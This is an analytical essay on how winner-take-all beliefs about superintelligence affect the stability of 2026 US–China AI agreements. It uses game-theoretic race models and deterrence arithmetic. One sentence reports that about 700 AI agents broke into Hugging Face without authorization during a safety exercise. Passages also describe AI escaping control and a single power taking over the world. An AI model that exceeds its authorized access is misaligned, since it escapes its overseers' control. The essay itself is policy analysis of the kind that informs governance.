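# Winner-take-all expectations and the stability of US–China agreements on AI

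## The belief and the agreements it could undermine

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and in 2026 their governments began to make small agreements about it. How far such agreements can go depends partly on the winner-take-all expectation, which is common in debates about AI. It holds that the first state to build superhuman AI will gain an advantage its rivals can never reverse. A government that believes this has an unusually strong reason to break a promise of restraint, because keeping the promise might mean losing the contest permanently. A government that only suspects its rival of holding this belief has much the same reason.

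### Three claims in one belief

The expectation packs together three claims, and a person can accept one of them without the others.

- *Being first matters.* The state that finishes second ends up worse off than the state that finishes first. Hardly anyone disputes this for a technology with both military and commercial uses. The argument is over how much worse.
- *The advantage is decisive.* The lead is large enough for its holder to dominate every other state, whatever they do in response.
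- *The advantage is permanent.* The losers cannot catch up later, or cannot do it in time to help themselves.

Nuclear history is a good reason to distinguish a decisive lead from a permanent one. The United States had the only atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. That monopoly was not permanent, and people still argue over whether it was decisive. A lead can also last a long time without deciding much. The United States Navy has outclassed its rivals since 1945, but Washington has never been able to use it to dictate terms to Moscow or Beijing.

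How well an agreement holds up depends heavily on how large and lasting its parties believe the advantage of being first would be. If being first merely helps, a government whose rival cheats can absorb the damage, respond and catch up. If the advantage is decisive, the damage is enormous, and if it is also permanent, the government will have no later chance to respond. Political talk about "winning the AI race" usually leaves unclear which of these the speaker means.

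The belief appeared in philosophy before it reached defense policy. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set out its main ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. He argued that whether the first developer would gain one depended on the speed of the "takeoff", his term for the transition from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. If the takeoff lasted only days, a project with a head start of a few months would probably finish before any other had started. Over decades, several projects would go through the transition at the same time, and none would be far ahead of the rest.

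The winner might then use its advantage to form a "singleton", Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That would make its lead permanent, because no rivals would be left to overtake it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned this conditional argument into a forecast with specific dates and countries. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that human-level AI was plausible by 2027, that AI systems would then take over AI research and compress perhaps a decade of progress into a year or less, and that the resulting superintelligence would be militarily decisive. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great a military advantage as the US-led coalition had in the 1991 Gulf War, when it routed a large Iraqi army with far better technology.

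Aschenbrenner wrote about Washington and Beijing, whereas Bostrom had written mostly about "projects". Aschenbrenner himself concluded that an early arms-control treaty on superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because both governments would see that falling months behind could mean falling behind forever. He thought breakout, in which one party quickly exceeds an agreed limit, would be too easy and too tempting. This is the strong form of the worry about US–China agreements, and it depends on all three claims.

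### The terms, and one that has changed its meaning

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Definitions vary, and Chinese usage often differs from American usage because the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Frontier AI refers to the most capable systems at a given time.

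A shared-holder arrangement is an agreement that lets the United States and China both keep frontier AI, within limits that bind both countries. No such arrangement exists today.

In September 2026 President Trump began using "super intelligence", usually shortened to "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, and that he plans to put the new term in all US documents. A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments is therefore a dialogue about AI in general, including chatbots. Newspapers have printed the officials' "SI" as one word, "superintelligence", which reads as though the two countries had opened talks on machines far beyond human ability. Trump's remarks about winning at SI could likewise be read as referring to either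 such machines or AI in general.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November. At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, they agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson quoted in the state-run Global Times (*Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials from both sides also discussed AI around their trade consultations just before the September summit. Those discussions probably explain why both governments then spoke of a "next" exchange rather than a first one.

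The September summit in Washington produced the only AI commitments that both governments have put in writing. The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese text is a State Council release, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes beside the American one. Both include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a date for the next exchange, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Separately, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

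Neither text defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without authorization. In a recent example, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally setting off a cyberattack that knocks out a hospital. Triolo said that before the announced channel could work, both governments would have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side.

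Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken for the administration on the dialogue. In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on November 10, he said the talks should guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, though neither September text mentions testing. Earlier, he had named uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as possible topics, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

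The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but he described the agreement in three different ways during the interview, which Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The broadest version was that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. A narrower one was that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The narrowest was that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved, which would seem to leave AI free to choose targets once an operation had begun. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump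 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

### The American and Chinese accounts compared

The two governments give nearly the same account of the September commitments, but their accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ. The Chinese account of that meeting is the one Global Times (2026) took from Xinhua, the state news agency.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
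| Name of the dialogue (September) | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree" on its establishment |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Beijing "respects the US side's wording" |
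| Military decisions (Shenzhen) | Both leaders agreed that humans should be involved | No mention |
| Guardrails (Shenzhen) | "Minimum" or "joint" guardrails, according to Trump | No mention; a call to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control |

Most of the September differences are small. The one about terminology is more odd than important. The White House announced an agreement on a word. In the statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied the agreement and continued to say "artificial intelligence".

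The difference between the American and Chinese accounts of Shenzhen matters more. Bessent described a mutual commitment about weapons and war. The Chinese side said Xi urged that AI always remain under human control, a phrase he had already used at the White House in September. The two accounts are compatible, and Beijing has not contradicted Bessent. But a general call for human control is not a pledge about military operations. The specific version rests on one American official's account of a conversation, and the two governments would have no common text to consult if they disagreed about what they had promised.

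The phrase "minimum guardrails" has an even weaker basis. It comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC on the day of the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump added that he and Xi had not gone into what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator and seems to have translated his words back into English, so even the exact wording is uncertain. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a White House press conference the next day and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations" for safety. "Minimum guardrails" does not appear in either of the September passages on AI or in the Chinese account of Shenzhen. It is unclear whether the White House ever put the phrase in a written text, and for now it is best treated as press-interview language. It still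 marks some change in tone, since The Straits Times noted that in September Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

It is also unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. VOA reported beforehand that it was likely around the APEC summit, and Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Afterwards, he and Trump described a conversation between the two presidents, not a working session of officials. The Korea Times had interpreted the "next exchange" as the presidents' own meeting, in which case the governments kept the date. If the phrase meant a meeting of experts, it remains unclear whether one took place.

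Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters listed two trade items for the meeting: the final details of tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the fate of a tariff truce. The truce expires on January 10, 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Neither Reuters nor Ng mentioned an AI item for Miami, though one could still be on the agenda.

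### Agreements that limit nothing

None of these commitments limits how capable either country's AI may become, how fast companies may train it, or how much computing power they may use. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Even if both sides hold to the understanding on military decisions, it covers how armed forces use AI, not what laboratories build. Competition also continued alongside the talks. On November 16, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in overseas data centers.

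A government fully convinced that the winner takes all could therefore sign everything on the 2026 list, comply fully, and still develop AI as fast as it can. The incident channel is the item most likely to trouble such a government, because a warning about a runaway system may reveal what a laboratory has built. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

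Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the September summit may already have achieved close to the most that the relationship can bear. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Nothing the two governments have signed so far has tested the winner-take-all expectation. The test would come if an agreement required one government to hold back a system it could build, when it was unsure whether the other was doing the same.

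## How the size of the prize changes each side's best choice

Game theorists analyze the decision to keep or break a promise of restraint by giving each outcome a number, called a payoff, and working out each side's best choice given what the other does. A pair of choices is stable (a "Nash equilibrium") when neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. If mutual restraint is stable, each government has a selfish reason to keep its promise as long as it expects the other to do the same. Whether restraint is stable depends heavily on how much better it is to finish first than second.

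### From a trust dilemma to a prisoner's dilemma

A small model from RAND, an American research organization, shows the effect of the prize. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) considers two identical countries that each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. Exactly one country gets there first and receives A, while the runner-up receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is below 50 percent. If at least one accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, war between great powers or AI that escapes control.

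RAND does not assign numbers to these quantities. For illustration, let x be 25 percent, B and c both be 2, and the prize for first place be 6. Each cell of the table lists the American payoff first.

| Prize for first place = 6 | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China restrains, the United States gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing, so it should restrain. If China races, the United States gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing, so it should race. China faces the same payoffs, so each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, but both countries prefer the first. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's parable of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

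Now raise the prize for first place from 6 to 14 and change nothing else.

| Prize for first place = 14 | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 8, 8 | 3, 9 |
| **US races** | 9, 3 | 6, 6 |

Racing now gives the United States a higher payoff whatever China does. It gets 9 from racing and 8 from restraint if China restrains itself, and 6 from racing and 3 from restraint if China races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual racing is the only stable outcome although both countries would prefer mutual restraint, which gives them 8 each instead of 6. Trust doesn't help, because the United States would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that China would keep its own.

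The tipping point is easy to find. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning by (0.5 − x), and winning is worth (A − B) more than losing. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and a trust dilemma when c is the larger side. With the numbers above, the change comes when the prize passes 10. A government that holds the winner-take-all expectation sees a very large A and a very small B, so it is likely to think that it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

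Researchers disagree about which game describes the real contest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a country's security as the country's own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". The formula leaves out disaster, so slowing down can only hurt a country, and the paper's conclusion largely follows from that omission. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race to superintelligence is dangerous enough to be a trust dilemma.

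Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also choose the stag hunt, but for a different reason. They point out that one country's use of an AI model doesn't stop another from using it, and that cooperation brings commercial gains. In RAND's terms, Katzke and Futerman think c is large, while Babic and Wong think A − B is smaller than people assume. Neither estimate is enough alone, because the best choice depends on how c compares with A − B.

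### Adding a leader and a laggard

The countries in RAND's model are identical, unlike the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one state to be ahead and examines when joining a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. The paper is a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

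Each state either pauses or races, and five quantities determine which is better:

- **Δ, the capability gap.** This is the leader's advantage. Zero means parity.
- **W, the winner's advantage.** Losing to a rival that builds superintelligence safely is worth 1 − W, and winning safely is worth 1. At W = 1 the winner takes all and the loser gets nothing.
- **C, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence.** Both states suffer it, whoever causes it. At C = 2, a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
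- **σ, uncertainty.** The larger it is, the more room there is for luck to overturn the leader's advantage.
- **s, the safety level.** A state that pauses has s = 1 and never causes a disaster. A state that races has s = 0.85, so if it wins there is a 15 percent chance of disaster.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

and the laggard wins the rest of the time. At parity the leader's chance is 50 percent. It is 73 percent when the gap equals σ, and 88 percent when the gap is twice σ.

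A state that races while its rival pauses also gets a boost, B = (1 − s)/σ, which is added to the exponent in its favor. (This B is unrelated to RAND's.) Skipping precautions helps a state exactly as much as an extra capability lead of 1 − s would.

Roussel and colleagues then work out how bad a disaster must be before pausing becomes the better choice. Write R for the rival's base probability of winning, meaning its chance when both states make the same choice. If the rival is pausing, a state does best to pause too when

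C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × R − 1

If the rival is racing, the state should pause anyway only when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × R − 1

Both thresholds rise with W, which is the effect of winner-take-all expectations. The more a state thinks it would lose by finishing second, the more it must fear disaster before it will pause. Both thresholds also rise with R. A state that would probably lose a fair contest gives up little by gambling, so the laggard always has the higher threshold.

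Depending on where C falls among the thresholds, the game has one of four outcomes.

| Name in the paper | What is stable | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Mutual pause only | Disaster looks so costly that racing makes no sense |
| Trust | Mutual pause and mutual racing | Each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects a race |
| Preemption | Mutual racing only | Fear of losing outweighs fear of disaster |
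| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader is safe enough to be careful, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake it |

The Trust outcome is the trust dilemma again. Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma but is somewhat broader.

Safe Harmony has no counterpart in RAND's model, where racing is always the best reply to racing. RAND's cost c falls on both countries as soon as either one accelerates, so a second racer adds no danger. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, only the winner's safety level counts, and a state that pauses still has some chance of winning safely. If C is high enough, pausing is that state's best choice even while its rival races.

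### A worked example

Roussel and colleagues give the formulas and chart the outcomes. The figures below are new calculations from those formulas, using s = 0.85, σ = 0.1 and C = 2, which makes the boost B equal to 1.5. Since C is 2, a state pauses whenever its threshold is 2 or lower.

| Gap and prize | Leader's threshold if the laggard pauses | Laggard's threshold if the leader pauses | Leader's threshold if the laggard races | What is stable |
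|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = 0, W = 1 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 8.86 | Mutual pause, mutual racing |
| Δ = 0.1, W = 1 | 0.39 | 2.79 | 4.31 | Mutual racing only |
| Δ = 0.1, W = 0.7 | Below 0 | 1.65 | 2.71 | Mutual pause, mutual racing |
| Δ = 0.2, W = 1 | Below 0 | 3.56 | 1.35 | Leader pauses, laggard races |

In every row, the laggard would pause while the leader races only if C were above 8, so at C = 2 it races whenever the leader does.

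When the two states are evenly matched, a mutual pause is stable even though the winner takes all. A state that breaks the pause raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent, but winning then carries a 15 percent risk of disaster, which cuts its value from 1 to 0.55. Breaking the pause is therefore worth about 0.45, less than the 0.50 from keeping it.

A modest gap makes racing the laggard's better choice. If it keeps to the pause, it has a 27 percent chance of winning, so pausing is worth 0.27. If it races, its chance rises to 62 percent and racing is worth 0.34. Only the laggard has the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma. The leader would still prefer a mutual pause, but it races because it expects the laggard to.

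If W is cut to 0.7, the loser of a safe contest still gets 0.3. This raises the laggard's payoff from pausing more than its payoff from racing, because it loses more often when it pauses. Pausing now gives it 0.49, compared with 0.46 for racing, so mutual restraint is stable again, as it is whenever W is below about 0.79. Mutual racing also remains stable, so a smaller prize makes an agreement possible but doesn't guarantee one. The two governments would still have to convince each other that they were complying.

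The formulas also cast doubt on Roussel and colleagues' claim that the temptation to sprint is greatest when the two states are neck and neck. In the winner-take-all example, a mutual pause is stable at parity but fails once the gap exceeds about 0.03. Racing is then the only stable outcome until the gap reaches about 0.17, where the leader becomes secure enough to pause whatever the laggard does. The danger of a forced race peaks at a gap of about 0.13, when the leader has roughly a 79 percent chance of winning.

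Two papers on related models also find that the gap and the prize have to be considered together. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is weak, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* considers a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of preeminence are high, such a pact can prevent a race only for certain sizes of gap.

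### When only one side holds the belief

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same W, but Washington and Beijing may well disagree about it. If the gap stays at 0.1 and the laggard thinks the winner takes all (W = 1) while the leader thinks the advantage is smaller (W = 0.7), the laggard's threshold is 2.79, so it races. The leader's threshold for pausing against a racing rival is 2.71, so it races too. If the beliefs are reversed, the laggard's threshold drops to 1.65, the leader's is 0.39, and mutual pause is stable.

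In this example, the agreement fails if only the laggard believes the race is winner-take-all, but it can survive if only the leader believes this. If the United States is ahead, as Chris McGuire thinks, an agreement's stability would depend more on Beijing's beliefs than on Washington's. But once the leader expects the laggard to race, it races too, whether or not it believes the race is winner-take-all. An American government that wrongly suspected Beijing of believing this could therefore break an agreement that both sides preferred to keep.

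This calculation assumes that each side knows what the other believes. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes a similar point about a different belief, that small leads settle the race. It suggests that a state might cut corners simply because it thinks its rival holds this belief, even if the state itself does not.

### Does it help to know how far the rival has got?

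The older models suggest that more information often does not make a race safer, even though monitoring is a standard part of arms control.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) introduced the model that most later ones adapt. Several teams differ in capability, and each chooses a safety level. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, always wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing and plays the same role as W. At full enmity, losing is as bad as a disaster.

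Armstrong and colleagues compared races in which teams know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everyone's. For two teams at full enmity, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give disaster risks of zero, 33 percent and 42 percent respectively. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety only if it is weak, so a disaster requires a weak winner, which is possible only if both teams are weak. If everyone's capability is public, even a strong leader cuts corners when it sees a rival close behind.

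When enmity is low and capability matters little, however, the risk can be lower if teams know everyone's capability. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 67 percent in that case, compared with 78 percent if teams know only their own capability.

Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed the assumption that the highest score always wins. They added a quantity called decisiveness, the inverse of σ in their formulas, which measures how reliably a small lead produces victory. Despite the similar name, it is unrelated to a decisive strategic advantage, and the size of the prize is a separate quantity in their model.

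The main finding is that public knowledge makes the race safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. With public knowledge, a state that is far behind can see that cutting corners won't help it, but two close rivals can see that they are close, and then both cut corners. The second effect is stronger when a small lead counts for a lot, which in the simulated case meant a decisiveness above 6. The worked example above uses σ = 0.1, which corresponds to a decisiveness of 10, so public knowledge would probably be more dangerous than private knowledge there.

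They also expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and nobody could tell how much a lead was worth. By 1942 American officials could forecast fairly well how much longer a bomb would take, and the race became more intense. If AI follows this pattern, sharing information about progress would help early in development but could do harm near the end.

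The historical evidence for the model is weaker than the mathematics, and the cases illustrate the model rather than test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the missile race of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 Washington had learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. Yet the American force grew to more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the buildup came after the fear of being behind had gone. The paper's example of close rivals with public information is the space race after Sputnik, which they admit probably carried less risk than many other technology races.

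RAND's model doesn't cover this question, because its two countries are equally capable and agree about the benefits and risks. Abraham and colleagues focus on a different kind of information, whether the rival is keeping its promise. They argue that cooperation requires ways to verify this, since each country will accelerate if it thinks the other is accelerating. In practice it could be hard to provide one kind without the other. An inspector who confirms that a laboratory has stayed below an agreed limit may also learn how close to the limit it is.

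| Model | Choice | Can disaster be worse than losing everything? | Knowledge of the rival's progress | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any level of safety | No | Compares none, own only, and public | More knowledge usually means more risk |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Any level of safety | No | Compares the same three cases | Public knowledge is safer than private unless small leads settle the race |
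| Abraham and colleagues | Baseline or accelerate | Yes | The countries are equal, so there is nothing to learn | Restraint is stable if the risk exceeds the gain from racing |
| Roussel and colleagues | Pause or race | Yes | Both states know the gap | Restraint is stable if C is high enough for both |

The third column explains much of the difference in tone. In the two older models, a state at full enmity considers its rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe. This is equivalent to setting C to zero, which also produces a race at parity in the worked example. The newer models leave more room for agreement mainly because they allow a government to fear a catastrophe more than its rival's victory.

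### Guesses in the numbers

Nobody has measured W, C or σ, and Roussel and colleagues don't estimate their values for the United States and China. A lead in test scores partly corresponds to Δ, but no one knows how to convert it into the model's units.

The only number with an empirical basis is the 15 percent risk from racing, and that basis is weak. Roussel and colleagues take the figure from surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. Those respondents were judging how dangerous AI is overall, but the model requires an estimate of how much danger racing adds. It also assumes that pausing removes all of the risk.

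The results are sensitive to these guesses. If racing carries a 5 percent risk, the threshold at parity rises from 1.59 to 2.93, and at C = 2 only racing is stable. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the threshold at parity falls to 0.76, and the laggard in the second row of the worked example would keep to the pause. The model also uses one number, 1 − s, for both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. In reality, the two may differ. A state might gain a lot of speed from a small risk, which would make restraint harder than the formulas suggest. The exact thresholds therefore deserve little confidence, but the direction of the effect is solid, because a bigger prize makes restraint harder to sustain in both RAND's model and that of Roussel and colleagues.

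These two models also leave out some real options, such as racing while spending more on safety or attacking a rival's project. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) found that the one-shot game ends in mutual sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that coming second could be an advantage if the follower benefits from the leader's work. All four models in the table treat each competitor as a single decision-maker, although in both countries companies develop much of the AI and officials disagree among themselves.

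All of these models end with exactly one winner, which is a more basic limitation when applying them to US–China agreements. Even the mutual "pause" in the model by Roussel and colleagues is a slow and careful race, because one state still builds superintelligence first and collects the prize. This locks in the laggard's worse odds and tempts the laggard to break the pause. None of the models includes a shared-holder arrangement, and the closest they come is a low value of W.

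They also mostly treat the race as a single decision, whereas governments choose repeatedly and can punish a rival that cheats. Abraham and colleagues include a second version in which the countries keep choosing until AGI arrives, and the threat of punishment can sometimes sustain restraint.

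## Why retaliation deters less when victory is permanent

No court or police force can make the United States or China keep an agreement, so an agreement between them lasts only if each side expects to gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. Each side usually expects this because the other would retaliate if it cheated. Under the current tariff truce, for example, either government could gain a brief advantage by raising its tariffs, but the other would raise its own in response, and both would then be worse off for a long time.

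This works only if the victim can still hurt the cheater afterwards. A victory that rivals can never reverse takes away that chance.

### Restraint in a repeated game

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two states each choose between restraint and racing every period, forever. Each gets 3 per period if both restrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The discount factor is 0.9, so each state values a payoff next period at 90 percent of the same payoff today.

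If both sides keep the agreement forever, each gets

3 + (3 × 0.9) + (3 × 0.9²) + … = 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30

Now suppose each side restrains until the other cheats and then races forever. A cheater gets 5 once and 1 in every later period:

5 + 0.9 × 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 14

Since 30 is more than 14, neither side cheats. With these payoffs the threat works for any discount factor of at least 0.5.

A permanent victory changes the calculation. Let q be the probability that cheating succeeds for good, before the other side can respond, and let V be the total value of that outcome to the cheater. If cheating fails, the cheater gets the usual 14. Restraint then holds only while

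qV + (1 − q) × 14 ≤ 30

| Value of a permanent win (V) | Highest q at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 30 | Any |
| 50 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 200 | 0.09 |

If the value of a permanent win, V, is 30, winning is worth no more than keeping the agreement, so a country never gains by cheating. If V is 100, a one-in-five chance of success is enough to make a country break the agreement, even though the punishment for failure is just as harsh.

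Patience normally makes agreements easier to keep, but here it barely helps, because the winner would enjoy its victory for as long as the two partners would have enjoyed their agreement. A V of 100 is the same as receiving 10 per period forever, so if the discount factor rises to 0.99, a permanent win is worth 1,000, while restraint is worth 300 and failed cheating 104. The highest safe q rises only from 0.19 to 0.22, and further increases in patience add almost nothing.

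*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries in which a breakout is final if the other side discovers it too late. No punishment follows, so deterrence depends on the chance of catching the cheater in time. With illustrative payoffs of 2.5 for mutual compliance, 3.2 for a successful breakout and 1 for an open race, a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter. The threshold is this low because the breakout payoff is only slightly higher than the compliance payoff. If the breakout payoff is 10 and the others stay the same, deterrence requires an 83 percent chance. Whether inspectors could achieve that depends partly on how fast AI advances.

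Retaliation also deters only if it leaves the other side worse off. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player gets 2 per round if both develop AI unsafely and 1 if both develop it safely. With those payoffs, threatening to race does not deter the other player. Mutual safety becomes the better outcome overall only when the risk that players can build up through unsafe choices exceeds about 13 percent.

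### How the danger of AI affects the calculation

A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that both governments are in a "suicide region", where each knows the technology is unsafe but fears its rival's victory more. It says the rational move is to ignore the risk of extinction, because everyone shares that risk but only the winner gets supremacy.

This claim is too strong, because a disaster harms the state that causes it just as much when others suffer too. Suppose a permanent win worth 100 comes with an even chance of a disaster that leaves the winner with nothing. V then falls to 50, and restraint holds for q up to 0.44 instead of 0.19. A rational government would take the danger into account, though a large enough prize could still outweigh it.

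Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that the threat of retaliation can deter racing when neither side can eliminate the other. Their model has two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both face a growing risk of a disaster that ends all profits. When this risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome, and when it is high, only pacing is stable. At intermediate levels of risk, either can last, and the threat of a future race can give both firms a reason to hold back now.

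Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, however, a firm that falls behind still earns profits, though smaller ones, and can catch up if the leader slows down. Only a disaster can permanently end its chance to compete. Under the winner-take-all expectation, a rival's victory can also do this, so the lagging side's threat to race later deters little if the leader will already have won by then.

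### One believer is enough

In the repeated game, suppose that q is 0.3, and that State A puts V at 30 while State B puts it at 100. Cheating is worth 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 14 = 18.8 to A, so A would keep the agreement. Cheating is worth 39.8 to B, so B would break the agreement.

If A knows this, it expects its rival to race whether or not A does. Restraint brings A nothing in the first period, then a 70 percent chance of an ordinary race, worth 9, and a 30 percent chance of permanent defeat. Even if defeat counts as 0 rather than a negative number, restraint is worth only 6.3. Racing from the start is worth 10, assuming that nobody wins permanently when both sides race openly. A therefore races, even though it sees no special prize in victory.

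In practice, A would be unsure what B believes. With these numbers, A keeps the agreement as long as it thinks the probability that B is a believer is below about 75 percent. But a government can place little value on dominating the world and still dread being dominated. If permanent defeat is worth −50 to A, the threshold falls to about 37 percent.

Suspicion can then grow even between two governments that both reject the belief. Suppose each puts V at 30 and defeat at −50, and each sees a 30 percent chance that the other is a believer. Both keep the agreement at first. Then one starts a large state computing program as insurance. If a believer would certainly start such a program and a cautious non-believer would do so half the time, the rival's estimate that it faces a believer rises from 30 to 46 percent, which is past the limit, so the rival races.

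Between equals, an agreement becomes unstable if either side believes that the winner will take all, or suspects strongly enough that the other side believes it. This differs from the one-shot model with a leader and a laggard, where it mattered a great deal which side held the belief.

### Fearon's commitment problem

Political scientists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight when war is costly and there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which both states would like the settlement, but at least one would later have an incentive to break it and no one can enforce it.

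Fearon's simplest example is two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Fearon adds that this is true no matter how long they expect to keep dealing with each other, because the one who trusts wrongly may not live to retaliate.

He expresses this as a condition. Set the value of everything in dispute at 1. Let p₁ be a state's chance of winning if it strikes first, p₂ its chance if it strikes second, and c and d the two sides' costs of fighting. No peaceful division can enforce itself when

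p₁ − p₂ > c + d

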